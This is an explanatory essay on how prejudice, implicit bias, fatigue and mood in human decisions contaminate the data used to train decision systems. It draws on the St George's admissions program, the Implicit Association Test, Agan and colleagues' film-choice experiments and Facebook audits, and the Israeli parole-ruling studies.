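# How human bias and mood contaminate the data that train decision systems

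## How human decisions become training data

A decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people or actions, such as which applicants a school should interview, which patient a doctor should see next, or when a car should brake. Developers often build these systems by having software copy decisions that people have already made, which spares them the difficult job of writing down what a good decision is. People decide partly by applying principles, which are the rules or weighings of reasons they would endorse on reflection for a class of decisions. But prejudice, bad nights and off days also affect their decisions, and therefore the records. Contamination is any influence on a recorded decision that is irrelevant under the decision-maker's own principles.

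### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's Hospital Medical School in London provides an early and well-documented case. *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988), puts the number of applicants at about 2,000 a year; IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* gives 2,500. About a quarter got an interview, and roughly 70 percent of those interviewed got an offer, so most applicants were rejected on the basis of their written forms.

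Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of the staff who read the forms, wrote a program to do this reading. He wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between readers. He studied how he and his colleagues made their choices, turned what he found into scoring rules, compared the program's results with the panel's, and adjusted the rules until, by 1979, the two matched closely. Lowry and Macpherson report a 90 to 95 percent correlation with the panel's gradings. IEEE Spectrum reports that the program's results matched the panel's 90 to 95 percent of the time, which is a different statistic. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

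In December 1986 two senior lecturers at the school, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced the Race Relations Act. The application form did not ask about race, but the Commission found that the program used surname and place of birth as a stand-in for it. By IEEE Spectrum's account, a non-European name alone could lower an applicant's score by 15 points. Women lost three points on average. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or racial origin. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* records that, within days, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures. The Commission served no formal notice on the school but criticised its staff. Many of them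 did not know what the program contained, and those who did had failed to report the bias.

Franglen chose the program's rules and tuned its weights by hand. No learning algorithm was involved, although later accounts, such as Eticas Foundation's *St. George’s Hospital Medical School racial and sexual discrimination*, describe the program as "trained" on a sample of past screenings. The case still matters to machine learning because Franglen's procedure was similar. He took past decisions as the standard, measured the program's agreement with them, and adjusted the rules until agreement was high. When colleagues questioned the rules about names and birthplaces, he answered that they came from earlier admissions data. That was probably true, but the earlier decisions were themselves biased. Lowry and Macpherson concluded that the program had added no bias of its own and had reflected what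 the selectors were already doing.

The agreement figure could not have revealed the bias, because it measured how well the program matched the selectors, and any penalty that the selectors also applied raised it. The figure was also too coarse to show an effect on 60 of 2,000 applicants. That is 3 percent, and in IEEE Spectrum's version the program and the panel already differed on 5 to 10 percent of cases.

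St George's still had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12 percent of its students had non-European names, against 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. IEEE Spectrum argues that investigators caught St George's only because its penalties were written into a program they could read. That seems right, and it makes the case unusual. When people sift applications by hand, the same penalty is spread across thousands of separate decisions and is not written down in any of them.

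### Labels, demonstrations and comparisons

Human decisions reach a learning system in three main forms. One is the label, a category or score that a person attaches to a case. Anyone who moves a message to the spam folder has labelled it, and the mail company can train a filter on millions of such moves. The panel's gradings at St George's were also labels.

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing a task, which a system then learns to imitate. One example is a car's log of its camera views and the driver's steering and braking on the way home from work. The driver drives as usual, without having to judge anything, so the log includes their habit of following too closely as well as their skill at merging smoothly.

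In a pairwise comparison, a person judges which of two options is better. For example, a chatbot user may see two draft replies and click the one they prefer. Developers use many such judgments to train a preference model, which tends to score the options people chose higher than the ones they passed over.

Comparisons avoid disagreement about what a score means. Olivier Sibony, who co-wrote the 2021 book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, explains in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that much of the disagreement in performance ratings comes from the scale, because two managers who rate an employee "four" may mean different things by it. If they are asked instead whether Julia's relationship skills are better than Claudia's, their answers will probably be similar. But comparisons don't remove prejudice against the people being compared. A selector who marks applicants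 down for a foreign name will also do so in a head-to-head choice when only one applicant has such a name. Comparisons also don't show how good either option is, since the better of two chatbot replies may still be bad.

In their basic form, none of these records includes the reason for the decision. At St George's, a rejection caused by an applicant's surname looked the same on file as one caused by weak grades.

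### What people decided and what happened afterwards

Labels, demonstrations and comparisons all record what people decided, but a developer can sometimes train on what happened afterwards instead. Franglen modelled the selectors' decisions, but St George's could have checked which students went on to qualify as doctors and built its scoring rules to predict that. A selector's prejudice would then have had no direct effect on the target.

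Human bias can also enter training data indirectly, through recorded outcomes. Outcomes exist only for the people whom the selectors let in, so a school has no exam results for the applicants it turned away. Many outcomes are also human decisions themselves. MIT Media Lab's *Supposedly fair algorithms can perpetuate discrimination* gives the example of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Nobody observes reoffending directly, so the figures come mainly from arrests, which depend on where the police patrol and whom they choose to stop. The software can predict arrests accurately and still carry over the biases of the officers who made them. Sunstein (2022) makes the more general point in *Governing by Algorithm* that discrimination can enter an algorithm through its inputs or through what its designers ask it to predict. Developers who train on outcomes therefore have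 to ask whose decisions produced them.

### The parts of a recorded judgment

It helps to write a recorded judgment as a sum:

recorded judgment = what the principle implies + stable bias + effect of the passing state + unexplained remainder

A triage officer is the clinician who decides how urgently each arriving patient needs care. Suppose the officer scores urgency from 0 to 100, and a score of 60 or more gets the patient a bed at once. At five in the morning, a 58-year-old woman arrives with tightness in her chest. The officer writes down 59, so she waits. The numbers below are invented, and in real life people could see only the last one.

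| Part | Meaning | In this decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the principle implies | The score the officer would endorse on reflection, given the facts and time to think | 70 |
| Stable bias | An error that points the same way each time for cases of this kind | −8, because the officer underrates chest pain in women |
| Effect of the passing state | The shift that comes from a temporary condition, compared with the officer's usual one | −5, because the officer is in the eleventh hour of a shift |
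| Unexplained remainder | Everything else | +2 |
| Recorded judgment | The entry in the file | 59 |

It took both the bias and the tiredness to keep this patient waiting. A system that trains on the file receives the 59, or perhaps only the word "wait". How the bias and the tiredness each affect what it learns depends on the pattern each follows across thousands of other entries.

Some of the remainder is chance, like a slip of the pen or a moment's inattention. But the officer may also have noticed something real that the file leaves out, such as the colour of the patient's skin or the way she held her arm. Someone who has only the file cannot tell a good reason that nobody wrote down from an accident.

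The sum is a simplification in other ways. Tiredness might increase the bias, in which case the parts multiply as well as add. The line between stable bias and passing state also depends on the officer's schedule. An officer who only works nights is usually exhausted, so exhaustion shifts every entry in the same direction and belongs with the stable bias.

### Bias, noise and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define bias as the average error in a set of judgments and noise as their unwanted variability. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of their book in the Michigan Law Review, describes their stopwatch demonstration, in which a person tries to time five laps of exactly ten seconds without looking at the dial. The variation among the laps is noise, and the gap between their average and ten seconds is bias.

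The two combine in a simple way. Speaking to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman gave the equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the triage officer sees four equivalent patients on four nights. Each should score 70, but the officer writes down 59, 65, 57 and 67. The errors are −11, −5, −13 and −3. Their average is −8, so the squared bias is 64. The errors deviate from that average by −3, +3, −5 and +5, and the mean of the squared deviations is 17, which is the squared noise. The mean squared error is 81, the sum of 64 and 17. The equation always balances because deviations from an average sum to zero, so the cross terms cancel.

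Reducing squared noise therefore improves accuracy as much as reducing squared bias by the same amount. But for anyone who learns from records, averaging over many entries shrinks the noise and not the bias. At St George's, for example, Franglen's fixed rules gave the same form the same score every time, which removed much of the inconsistency that had bothered him but kept the selectors' shared prejudice.

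Kahneman also told Nesterak that people can recognise bias in a single decision, as when an employer turns a woman down because she is a woman, while noise shows up only in statistics. He is right about noise but seems too optimistic about bias, at least in records, because they leave out the reason for the decision. A reader can't tell from the number 59 how the officer views chest pain in women.

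Occasion noise is the noise that comes from the same person deciding differently at different times. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. In the sum above, occasion noise covers the effect of the passing state and the chance part of the remainder. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish it from steadier differences between people, such as one judge being harsher than another.

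Those steadier differences make the word "bias" ambiguous. The Michigan review points out that if only some judges are harsh towards defendants of colour, the book would classify their harshness as noise, because it is a stable pattern that varies from judge to judge. Both descriptions can be true, and how the harshness affects a data set depends on whose decisions it contains. Averaging one harsh judge's decisions will not remove the harshness, because it pushes them in the same direction each time. When the records of a hundred judges are pooled, part of it becomes disagreement among them, but the average still shifts unless other judges lean equally far the other way.

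### The test for contamination

The definition of noise includes the word "unwanted", and *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* asks who it is unwanted by. It also asks why, if some judges are lenient and others average, the lenient ones count as noisy. Kahneman's answer is that noise is a problem where an organisation wants its judgments to be consistent, whereas nobody wants all film reviewers to agree. That works for an insurance company setting premiums, but it lets whoever runs the organisation set the standard.

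An influence on a decision counts as contamination if the person who made the decision would, on reflection, call it irrelevant. Most triage officers would immediately say this about being in the eleventh hour of a shift. They might hesitate about the patient's sex, since sex can bear on the likelihood of some illnesses. They could accept it as a reason to that extent and reject the further eight points.

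The selectors at St George's are a harder case. Lowry and Macpherson suggested that a selector might mark down foreign names out of worry about poor English. They replied that everyone who applied on that form would have had a good command of the language, so even this possible reason didn't justify the penalty. For women, the possible worry was time off for family commitments. The editorial called this worry unpopular but valid, though it rejected refusing women as the remedy. A selector might have thought it over and kept the penalty, which would then pass the test but still be discrimination. The test finds departures from a person's principles, so it can't rule out bad principles held sincerely.

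Whether information is relevant also depends on the question the person deciding has to answer. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* describes a fingerprint analyst who changes a verdict after hearing that the ballistics evidence suggests a different conclusion. Kahneman counts this as bias. Ballistics evidence bears on whether the suspect is guilty, but the analyst's job was to say whether two prints match.

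Emotion causes the most trouble. Suppose a triage doctor feels afraid for a patient and moves him to the front of the queue. If the fear comes from the patient's grey skin and laboured breathing, it is a response to real danger, perhaps a quicker one than the doctor could put into words, and the doctor would stand by it on reflection. If the fear is left over from a near-collision on the drive to work, it is an incidental emotion, one caused by something other than the matter being decided, and the doctor would disown it. The feeling and the entry in the file could be identical in both cases. A doctor who lost a patient with similar symptoms last week may be unable to say how much of the fear comes from experience and how much from shock.

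## Implicit bias in recorded choices

A selector at St George's could have marked down an applicant with a foreign name for different reasons and recorded the same low score. If he thought that people with such names didn't belong in medicine, he was openly prejudiced. If he used the name as a clue to something the form didn't show, such as how well the applicant spoke English, he was practising statistical discrimination. That requires no dislike of anyone, and he might have been right about the average but wrong about this applicant. If he believed that names were irrelevant, but the name still made the application seem a little weaker to him, he showed implicit bias, an automatic tendency to treat social groups differently that the person may not intend or endorse.

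These reasons are easier to tell apart by changing the conditions than by reading the file. If the school had supplied every applicant's English exam result, a selector who used names only as a clue to English would no longer have needed them. An openly prejudiced selector would have carried on as before. A selector with an implicit bias might have been less biased with more time for each form, although the evidence for that is mixed. Most real selectors probably act on a mix of these reasons.

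Psychologists use the word "implicit" in two ways. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl et al., 2021) recommends it for measures that assess an attitude indirectly, without asking about it. Other psychologists use it for mental processes that run automatically, which *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai et al., 2019) describes as relatively fast, efficient, unintentional and hard to control. Indirect measures and automatic processes don't always go together, since someone can make a deliberate effort on an indirect test, and a gut reaction can affect how someone fills in a questionnaire.

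### How the Implicit Association Test works

The best-known tool for studying implicit bias is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. By 2021 it had appeared in more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles. In the race version, a person sees faces and words one at a time and sorts each by pressing a left or right key as quickly as they can. The categories assigned to the keys change over the course of the test's seven blocks.

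| Block | Left key | Right key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Black faces | White faces |
| 2 | Bad words | Good words |
| 3 and 4 | Black faces and bad words | White faces and good words |
| 5 | White faces | Black faces |
| 6 and 7 | White faces and bad words | Black faces and good words |

In the combined blocks, faces and words alternate. Someone who links good things with White people more readily than with Black people should find blocks 3 and 4 easier and answer faster there than in blocks 6 and 7. Researchers usually give some participants the two pairings in the opposite order, in case the order affects response times.

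The usual score, called D, expresses the difference in speed relative to how much the person's times vary. *The IAT shows no evidence for Kandinsky's color-shape associations*, a study of whether people link certain colours with certain shapes, sets out the arithmetic. Applied to the blocks above, and with the exclusions that Greenwald and colleagues recommend, it goes like this:

1. Drop any response that took longer than 10 seconds. Drop the whole person if more than a tenth of their responses took under 300 milliseconds, because people that fast are pressing keys without trying to be right.
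2. Subtract the average time in block 3 from the average time in block 6, then divide by the standard deviation of the times in those two blocks.
3. Do the same with blocks 4 and 7.
4. Average the two results.

Suppose someone averages 780 milliseconds in block 3 and 900 in block 6, with a standard deviation of 300. The difference divided by the standard deviation is 120 / 300 = 0.40. If the averages in blocks 4 and 7 are 720 and 810, with the same standard deviation, the result is 90 / 300 = 0.30. D is the mean of the two results, 0.35. Each difference is divided by the standard deviation because people who are generally slow or erratic tend to show larger gaps in milliseconds.

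Several of these steps could have been done differently. Richetin, Costantini and colleagues (2015), in *Should We Stop Looking for a Better Scoring Algorithm*, compared 420 ways of scoring the same kind of data. The methods differed in how they treated errors, very slow answers and practice trials.

Researchers also dispute what a score of zero means. Greenwald and colleagues took it to mean no preference between the groups. Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the true neutral point is about half a standard deviation higher, so that the test overstates the share of people with a pro-White preference by about 30 percent. Greenwald and colleagues responded with an analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 people, in which the relations among different IAT scores were consistent with a neutral point almost exactly at zero. Their conclusion depends on a theory of how people's associations should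 fit together, so someone who doubts the theory can still doubt that zero is neutral.

### What a score tells about a person

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. For the IAT it averages 0.50 across 58 studies, according to a review that Greenwald and colleagues cite. Scores from different parts of a single sitting agree more closely, with an average internal consistency of 0.80 across 257 studies. Greenwald and colleagues infer that about half of the variation in scores comes from something lasting about the people. By the same reasoning, roughly 30 percent comes from something systematic about the occasion and 20 percent is measurement noise. An IAT score therefore has much the same parts as the triage officer's urgency score, with a stable part, a passing part and a remainder.

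Critics cite lower correlations. The Replication Index blog post *defund implicit bias research* (2020) gives 0.4 for tests taken a few hours apart and 0.22 to 0.30 for tests taken a few days apart. The lowest figures come from a large 2016 study by Lai and colleagues, which used a shortened test, and shorter tests are less reliable. Even a correlation of 0.50 is too low to judge a person by one sitting, as Greenwald and colleagues themselves say.

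They compare the IAT to a blood pressure reading, which doctors repeat before they diagnose anything. When researchers averaged eight IATs per person over two years, the reliability of the average rose to 0.89. This is what the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements gives for a single-test reliability of 0.50:

8 × 0.50 / (1 + 7 × 0.50) = 0.89

Those eight tests were about alcohol, however, and people's associations with race may not behave the same way.

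Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg proposed in 2017 that the test measures situations more than people. On their view, a person's surroundings bring certain associations to mind, so individual scores change with the surroundings while the average for a group or place stays stable. The group average was stable in *Implicit and Explicit Measurement of Work-Related Age Attitudes and Age Stereotypes*, where participants averaged 0.34 on a test about older workers and 0.35 about a week later. But a stable average doesn't show that this view is right, because averaging many people would also cancel the noise in a test of lasting personal differences.

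Connor and Evers replied in 2020 that the test probably measures a property of individuals, but noisily. The 0.89 figure supports their view, as does the finding that scores taken at long intervals agree about as well as scores taken within two days. If only the situation mattered, repeated testing shouldn't distinguish people so consistently. Payne and his colleagues could fairly respond that people stay in much the same situations for years, with the same jobs, neighbours and news.

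Whether implicit bias comes from the person or the workplace matters less for a training set than for the study of persons. If every selector at a school works in the same office, with the same folklore about which applicants do well, a bias that comes from the office pushes all their decisions in the same direction. A system that copies those decisions will learn the bias, even if the selectors would lose it in another job. The source matters more to someone trying to reduce bias in the records, since replacing the selectors won't help if the office is the cause.

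### Scores and behaviour

A 2009 meta-analysis led by Greenwald, which pooled the results of many studies, found that on socially sensitive topics, implicit measures correlated with behaviour more strongly than people's own reports of their attitudes did. According to Forscher and colleagues, later meta-analyses by Oswald and colleagues in 2013 and Kurdi and colleagues in 2019 did not support that finding.

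Researchers still describe this evidence very differently. *A Diffusion Model Approach for Understanding the Impact of 17 Interventions* cites all three meta-analyses, among others, as robust evidence that implicit measures are related to behaviour. The editorial *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test* concludes that the test predicts behaviour weakly and adds negligible predictive power to self-reports.

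The link between implicit bias and behaviour can be reliable and still very small. Among the studies that Forscher and colleagues collected, the average correlation between implicit measures and behaviour was 0.09, so differences in scores account for less than 1 percent of the variation in behaviour. Measurement noise hides some of the link, but correcting for a reliability of 0.50 in the implicit measures raises the correlation only to about 0.13, or to 0.18 if the measures of behaviour were equally unreliable.

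Recorded decisions can be heavily biased even if these correlations are weak, because the correlations only reflect differences in bias between people. If every selector took three points off for a foreign name, the correlation would be zero because no test could predict who took off more, but every candidate with a foreign name would still be scored three points too low. The weak correlations do show that a developer would gain little by giving selectors an IAT and keeping only the low scorers' decisions.

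Changing people's scores on implicit measures has also done little to change their behavior. Forscher and colleagues pooled 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, in which researchers tried to shift these scores. Exercises that weakened associations, or gave people a goal such as avoiding bias, lowered scores by less than 0.3 standard deviations. Straining people's mental resources raised scores by 0.24 standard deviations, but only in student samples.

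Behaviour changed less than test scores did. Exercises aimed directly at weakening associations changed behaviour by 0.10 standard deviations, an effect described in the paper as trivial. Procedures that made people feel threatened changed behaviour by 0.39 standard deviations but barely changed the scores. Overall, the changes in scores did not account for the changes in behaviour. If the test measured a cause of biased behaviour, lowering the score should have reduced the behaviour too.

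That is evidence against a simple causal explanation, but it is far from refuting one. Only 3 percent of the samples involved an intensive programme over several sessions, and only about a sixth included any behavioural task. Most participants were university students. Noise in the measures could also have hidden a real effect.

### Whether the bias has to be unconscious

Suppose a selector knows that foreign names put him off. He disapproves of this bias and resolves to ignore it, but by the eightieth form of the evening he has stopped trying. The bias contaminates his decisions even though he is aware of it, because they depend on names, which are irrelevant by his own principles.

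Unconscious influences can also be good, like the cues that alarm a triage doctor before he can name them. So being unconscious is neither necessary nor sufficient for an influence to contaminate the data. It would also be hard to check whether an influence was unconscious. Greenwald and colleagues note that memory researchers had shown by the early 1990s that indirect measures are not pure indicators of unconscious processes. A file of old decisions provides even less evidence than a laboratory test.

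Records could be defined as contaminated if the choices in them depend on group membership, whatever the selector's psychology. An outsider can check for this, for example by putting different names on identical applications and comparing the results. The definition also matches what a learning system can pick up, because a system trained on the same set of scores will learn the same penalty whether the selector was openly prejudiced, judged applicants by group averages or was implicitly biased.

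It seems better to treat a recorded choice's dependence on group membership as a warning sign of possible contamination than as proof of it. Some choices depend on group membership without being contaminated, such as when a triage officer properly considers a patient's sex or a selector applies a penalty that they sincerely endorse.

When a person's choices penalise a group, a system trained on the resulting data doesn't always penalise that group too. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) follows Barocas and Selbst in separating biased decisions from biased samples, and says that a system will reproduce the bias in both cases. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) gives a counterexample for samples. If a manager hires Black applicants only when they are exceptionally good, the Black employees he hires will perform unusually well, and software that predicts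 performance from their records will favour Black applicants. Software trained on the manager's hiring decisions instead would still learn to reject them.

### A model of fast and slow choices

The IAT measures how quickly people press keys, whereas a training set records their choices. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* argues that the key question about implicit measures is whether their conditions resemble those of real decisions, such as time pressure and ambiguity. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied choices more directly by varying the time pressure on people, training software on their choices, and measuring how much the software favoured one group.

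Agan and her co-authors start from the premise that people don't always choose what they want. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago gives the example of someone who grabs a doughnut at a breakfast buffet but would have taken a banana after a moment's thought. For convenience, Agan and her co-authors call the considered choice the person's "preference", though they grant that nobody can know for certain what someone truly prefers. A preference in this sense is close to what a principle would imply, but it can also be a mere taste.

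They write the chance that a person engages with an item, by clicking on it for instance, as:

Pr(engage) = logistic(u × (1 − b × g))

Here u is how much the person values the item, and g is 1 if the item comes from an out-group member and 0 if it comes from someone in the person's own group. The penalty b is larger when people choose fast. The logistic function turns any number into a probability, which is 50 percent at zero, higher for positive numbers and lower for negative ones.

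An item with u = 2 has an 88 percent chance of being clicked if it comes from the person's own group. If it comes from the out-group, the chance is 86 percent for an unhurried person with b = 0.1 and 77 percent for a rushed person with b = 0.4. These values of b are invented, but they show why software that ranks items by clicks will place out-group items lower than people's preferences warrant, and lower still if the clicks were hasty.

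The formula works as described only when u is positive. At u = −2, the own-group item gets a click 12 percent of the time, and the penalty for rushed choices raises the out-group item to 23 percent, which turns the penalty into an advantage. This would affect the paper's experiment, where participants chose about 18 percent of the out-group films they saw, a rate that corresponds to about −1.5 inside the logistic function. Subtracting the penalty, as in logistic(u − b × g), would avoid the problem and preserve the main prediction that software should still pick up more group bias from fast choices than from slow ones.

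### The film experiments

Agan and colleagues asked people online to choose films to watch from a set of 42. Each film came with a real review and the name of a supposed recommender. The researchers assigned the names at random from a list that signaled race and gender, so a film's quality did not affect which name it carried. Participants saw three films at a time and would get a link to watch one of those they chose. An own-group recommender was one who seemed to share the participant's race or gender.

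The researchers also assigned time pressure at random. Rushed participants had five minutes, were told this wasn't much time, and watched a clock count down in milliseconds. The others had fifteen minutes and a clock that counted in minutes. One rushed participant wrote that "the timer was kind of scary to be honest".

The team then trained one model on choices from the rushed condition and another on choices from the unhurried one. Each was a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The inputs included the film's rating, whether it was in the participant's favourite genre, and the race and gender of both participant and recommender. Both models ranked films for the same set of people, whose choices had not been used in training.

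| | Own-group favouritism in unhurried choices | In rushed choices | Own-group lead in ranking trained on unhurried choices | Trained on rushed choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1 (981 people) | 1.4 percentage points | 3.1 points | About 1 place | 2.7 places |
| Experiment 2 (753 white men) | 0.8 points, not significant | 0.5 points, not significant | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

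Experiment 1 came out as predicted. The unhurried figure is uncertain, since it is 0.9 points in the regression table, which is not distinguishable from zero. Either way, rushing made a difference of about two points.

In Experiment 2, rushing made no clear difference to the choices, and the estimated effect was towards less group bias. The estimates are imprecise enough to allow own-group favouritism of more than two points in either condition, so the experiment doesn't rule out a bias. Averaging the two experiments' estimates, weighted by their precision, gives about 1.1 points of extra bias from rushing, with a standard error of 0.8. The choices alone are therefore only suggestive evidence that haste increases group bias.

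The paper puts more emphasis on the rankings, where a gap appeared in Experiment 2 even though it was hard to see in the choices. It explains that a model groups similar cases together and averages out much of the variation that hides a small difference between groups. In a simulation with a sample of 1,000 and a true gap of one percentage point, the average p-value fell from 0.030 for raw clicks to 0.002 for a model's predictions. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no true gap. Ranking also magnifies small differences, since a film that is slightly more likely to get a click can move up several places.

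But that simulation builds in a true gap. A model that learns a chance difference from a few hundred people's choices will apply it just as consistently to every film it ranks, and the gap will look just as solid. The explanation also doesn't account for why the rushed choices in Experiment 2 produced a more lopsided ranking than the unhurried ones, despite containing slightly less favouritism. Still, the rankings show that a model can treat groups differently even when a check of its training data finds no significant difference.

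The results of Experiment 1 could also reflect statistical discrimination, with people deliberately using names as a sensible clue to whether they would like a film. The paper rejects this explanation because names should then have mattered without the rush as well. But hurried people also had less information. One complained that the clock was too fast to read any of the recommendations. Someone who can't read the review may rely more on the name, on the theory that people like them enjoy similar films, so rushing would increase statistical discrimination too. A version of the experiment that limited thinking time but ensured that everyone had read the reviews would help to separate this explanation from implicit bias.

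A third experiment tested how the rankings affect people's choices. All participants were white men choosing in a hurry. Some saw the films in random order, while others saw them in an order from a model trained on the rushed choices in Experiment 2. The model put own-group films about eight places higher. With the random order, own-group favouritism was 0.8 points and not significant. The model's order added 3.5 points. People tend to start at the top of a list, so some of the apparent bias in the new clicks came from the order of the films.

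A larger trial may settle whether rushing increases bias. Its registration, *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), which shares the paper's title, describes two planned comparisons of 1,600 white men each. One repeats the five-minute limit and the other uses a one-minute limit, because the researchers don't know how short the limit must be to make people choose automatically. Each comparison could detect an increase in bias of 2.1 points, the size of the effect in Experiment 1. In March 2026 the registry still listed the trial as in development and showed no results. In May 2026 the economics index EconPapers still listed the original study by Agan and colleagues as a working paper.

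### The Facebook audits

Agan and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in two Facebook products. News Feed ranks posts from a user's friends, and People You May Know suggests new friends. People scroll past posts quickly but tend to think before adding a friend. In a survey of 300 users, respondents reported deliberating more over friend suggestions than over posts, by 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index. If people are more biased when they choose quickly, News Feed should favour the user's own group more than People You May Know does.

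In the United States, 662 people shared their screens over Zoom while research staff recorded the first 60 posts in their News Feeds and each poster's apparent race. Participants rated how much they wanted to see each post, from 1 to 7. Posts from people of the participant's own race appeared 1.19 places higher (standard error 0.21) than equally wanted posts from others. The staff also recorded 60 friend suggestions for each of 436 participants. The team detected no own-group advantage in these suggestions and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places.

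The team repeated the audit with 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. News Feed placed posts from friends of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher than equally wanted posts from others. Both Hindu and Muslim users saw the other group's posts lower down. For friend suggestions the difference was about a fifth of a place, but the sample was smaller, so a difference of up to 0.84 places can't be ruled out.

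Participants didn't say that they preferred posts from their own group. They had little apparent reason to hide such a preference, since they didn't know that the study was about race, and none of the 50 whom the researchers asked guessed it. Family ties don't explain the News Feed gap in the United States, which remained among posts from people outside the family. Closeness in general could still explain it. If someone writes every day to a few old friends who happen to share their race, News Feed could rank those friends' posts higher because of that contact, even when a particular post is dull.

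The study also collected the ten posts that each of about 100 American users had most recently liked, reacted to or commented on. Of these, 59.9 percent came from the user's own group, compared with 50.5 percent of the first ten posts in the feed and 44.7 percent of the posts that users most wanted to see. The study interprets this as a double penalty, in which the feed favours the user's own group and the user then favours it again. However, its summary table shows that 60.1 percent of all the recorded posts from people came from the user's own group. The figures come from different sets of participants and may count posts differently, but on this comparison users responded to their own group's posts roughly in proportion to how often those posts appeared.

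The paper acknowledges that the two feeds differ in more than speed, and that the researchers can't see how either one works. News Feed ranks posts from people the user already knows, whereas the other feature ranks people the user might want to add. The ratings also differed, because participants said how much they wanted to see a post but only how familiar a suggested friend was. The audits are good evidence that News Feed favoured users' own groups more than users said they wanted, but much weaker evidence that hurried scrolling was the cause.

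## Mood, fatigue and other passing states

A state-dependent decision varies with the decider's temporary condition, such as mood, hunger or tiredness, while the case stays the same. A selector's tiredness, or his cheerfulness after his team wins, affects whichever applicants he happens to be assessing at the time, whereas a habit of marking down foreign names affects the same group every year.

Real records rarely show the same case decided twice with the decision-maker in a different state, such as a parole request heard both before and after lunch. Researchers therefore compare different cases decided in different states and argue that the cases were alike on average. This is easy to argue when they assign the states at random in a laboratory, plausible when the state depends on a football result, and much harder to sustain when it depends on a timetable that lawyers or court staff can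 influence. Most disputes in this field are about whether the cases were alike on average.

Researchers also need to know whether an emotion came from the case itself, like a triage doctor's fear at a patient's grey skin, or from something unrelated to the judgment. Psychologists call the first kind integral emotion and the second incidental emotion. Experimenters create incidental emotion with things like music or a bad smell.

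### How a passing state could change a decision

One proposed mechanism is that people often judge a case by how they feel about it, and can easily mistake a mood they were already in for a reaction to the case. For example, a judge in a good mood feels comfortable while listening to an asylum seeker and takes that comfort as a sign that the story is credible. If this is right, the effect should shrink when the judge remembers the real reason for his good mood.

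A good mood might also weaken people's response to norms. A happy person may feel less of the discomfort that usually stops people from breaking a rule, while caring just as much about the results. If so, a good mood would change only decisions that involve a norm.

Tiredness could work differently, by pushing people towards whichever option takes the least effort. For a parole judge, that is refusing parole, which leaves the prisoner where he is. For a nurse on a telephone helpline, it may be telling the caller to see a doctor that day. Tiredness would then make the judge harsher and the nurse more cautious, so the direction of its effect would depend on the job.

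### The Israeli parole rulings

The best-known evidence comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges, advised by a criminologist and a social worker, sat on two boards that handled about 40 percent of the country's parole requests. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

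Prisoners heard first in a session got a favourable ruling about 65 percent of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 percent after the break. All eight judges were more lenient at the start of their sessions than at the end. The first three prisoners in a session had similar records to the last three, with an average of 1.91 previous incarcerations compared with 1.95, and about 98 percent of both groups had a rehabilitation programme waiting for them.

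Danziger and colleagues suspected that tired judges fall back on refusal because it is easier. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and the written decisions ran to 90 words instead of 47. Nearly half of the refusals only postponed the case, which still left the prisoner in prison. The explanation fits earlier research on German car buyers, who accepted the manufacturer's default options more often as they worked through a long series of choices.

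But the researchers did not measure tiredness, hunger or mood. Every break combined food with rest, so we can't tell from the rulings which of the two made the difference. When the researchers analyzed the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed together, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. They took this as a hint that making decisions tires judges more than the passage of time does, although the two measures were too closely correlated (0.72) to separate their effects confidently.

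The famous fall to zero in the rate of favorable rulings is also steeper than what most prisoners faced, because many sessions ended before the late positions where the rate was lowest. In their supplement, Danziger and colleagues report a fall of about 45 percentage points instead of 65 when they count only 80 percent of the cases in each session.

They also asked 16 parole board members which of three patterns best described the rulings. Fifteen said the order of cases made no difference, one thought prisoners did better later in a session, and nobody chose the pattern in the data. The members rated the judge's mood among the least important influences. The survey asked what affects rulings, not what should, but people who don't believe case order matters would be unlikely to defend it as a reason, so if case order did change the rulings, it would count as contamination.

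### Case order and lawyers

The study's conclusion depends on prisoners reaching the judge in an order unrelated to the strength of their cases. Within six months, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard disputed that assumption in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011). They re-examined the original data, added 227 decisions from 12 hearing days, and interviewed people involved in the hearings, including three attorneys and a judge. They learned that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session. In their data, prisoners without a lawyer made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15 percent of the time, against 35 percent for those with a lawyer. They also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases first.

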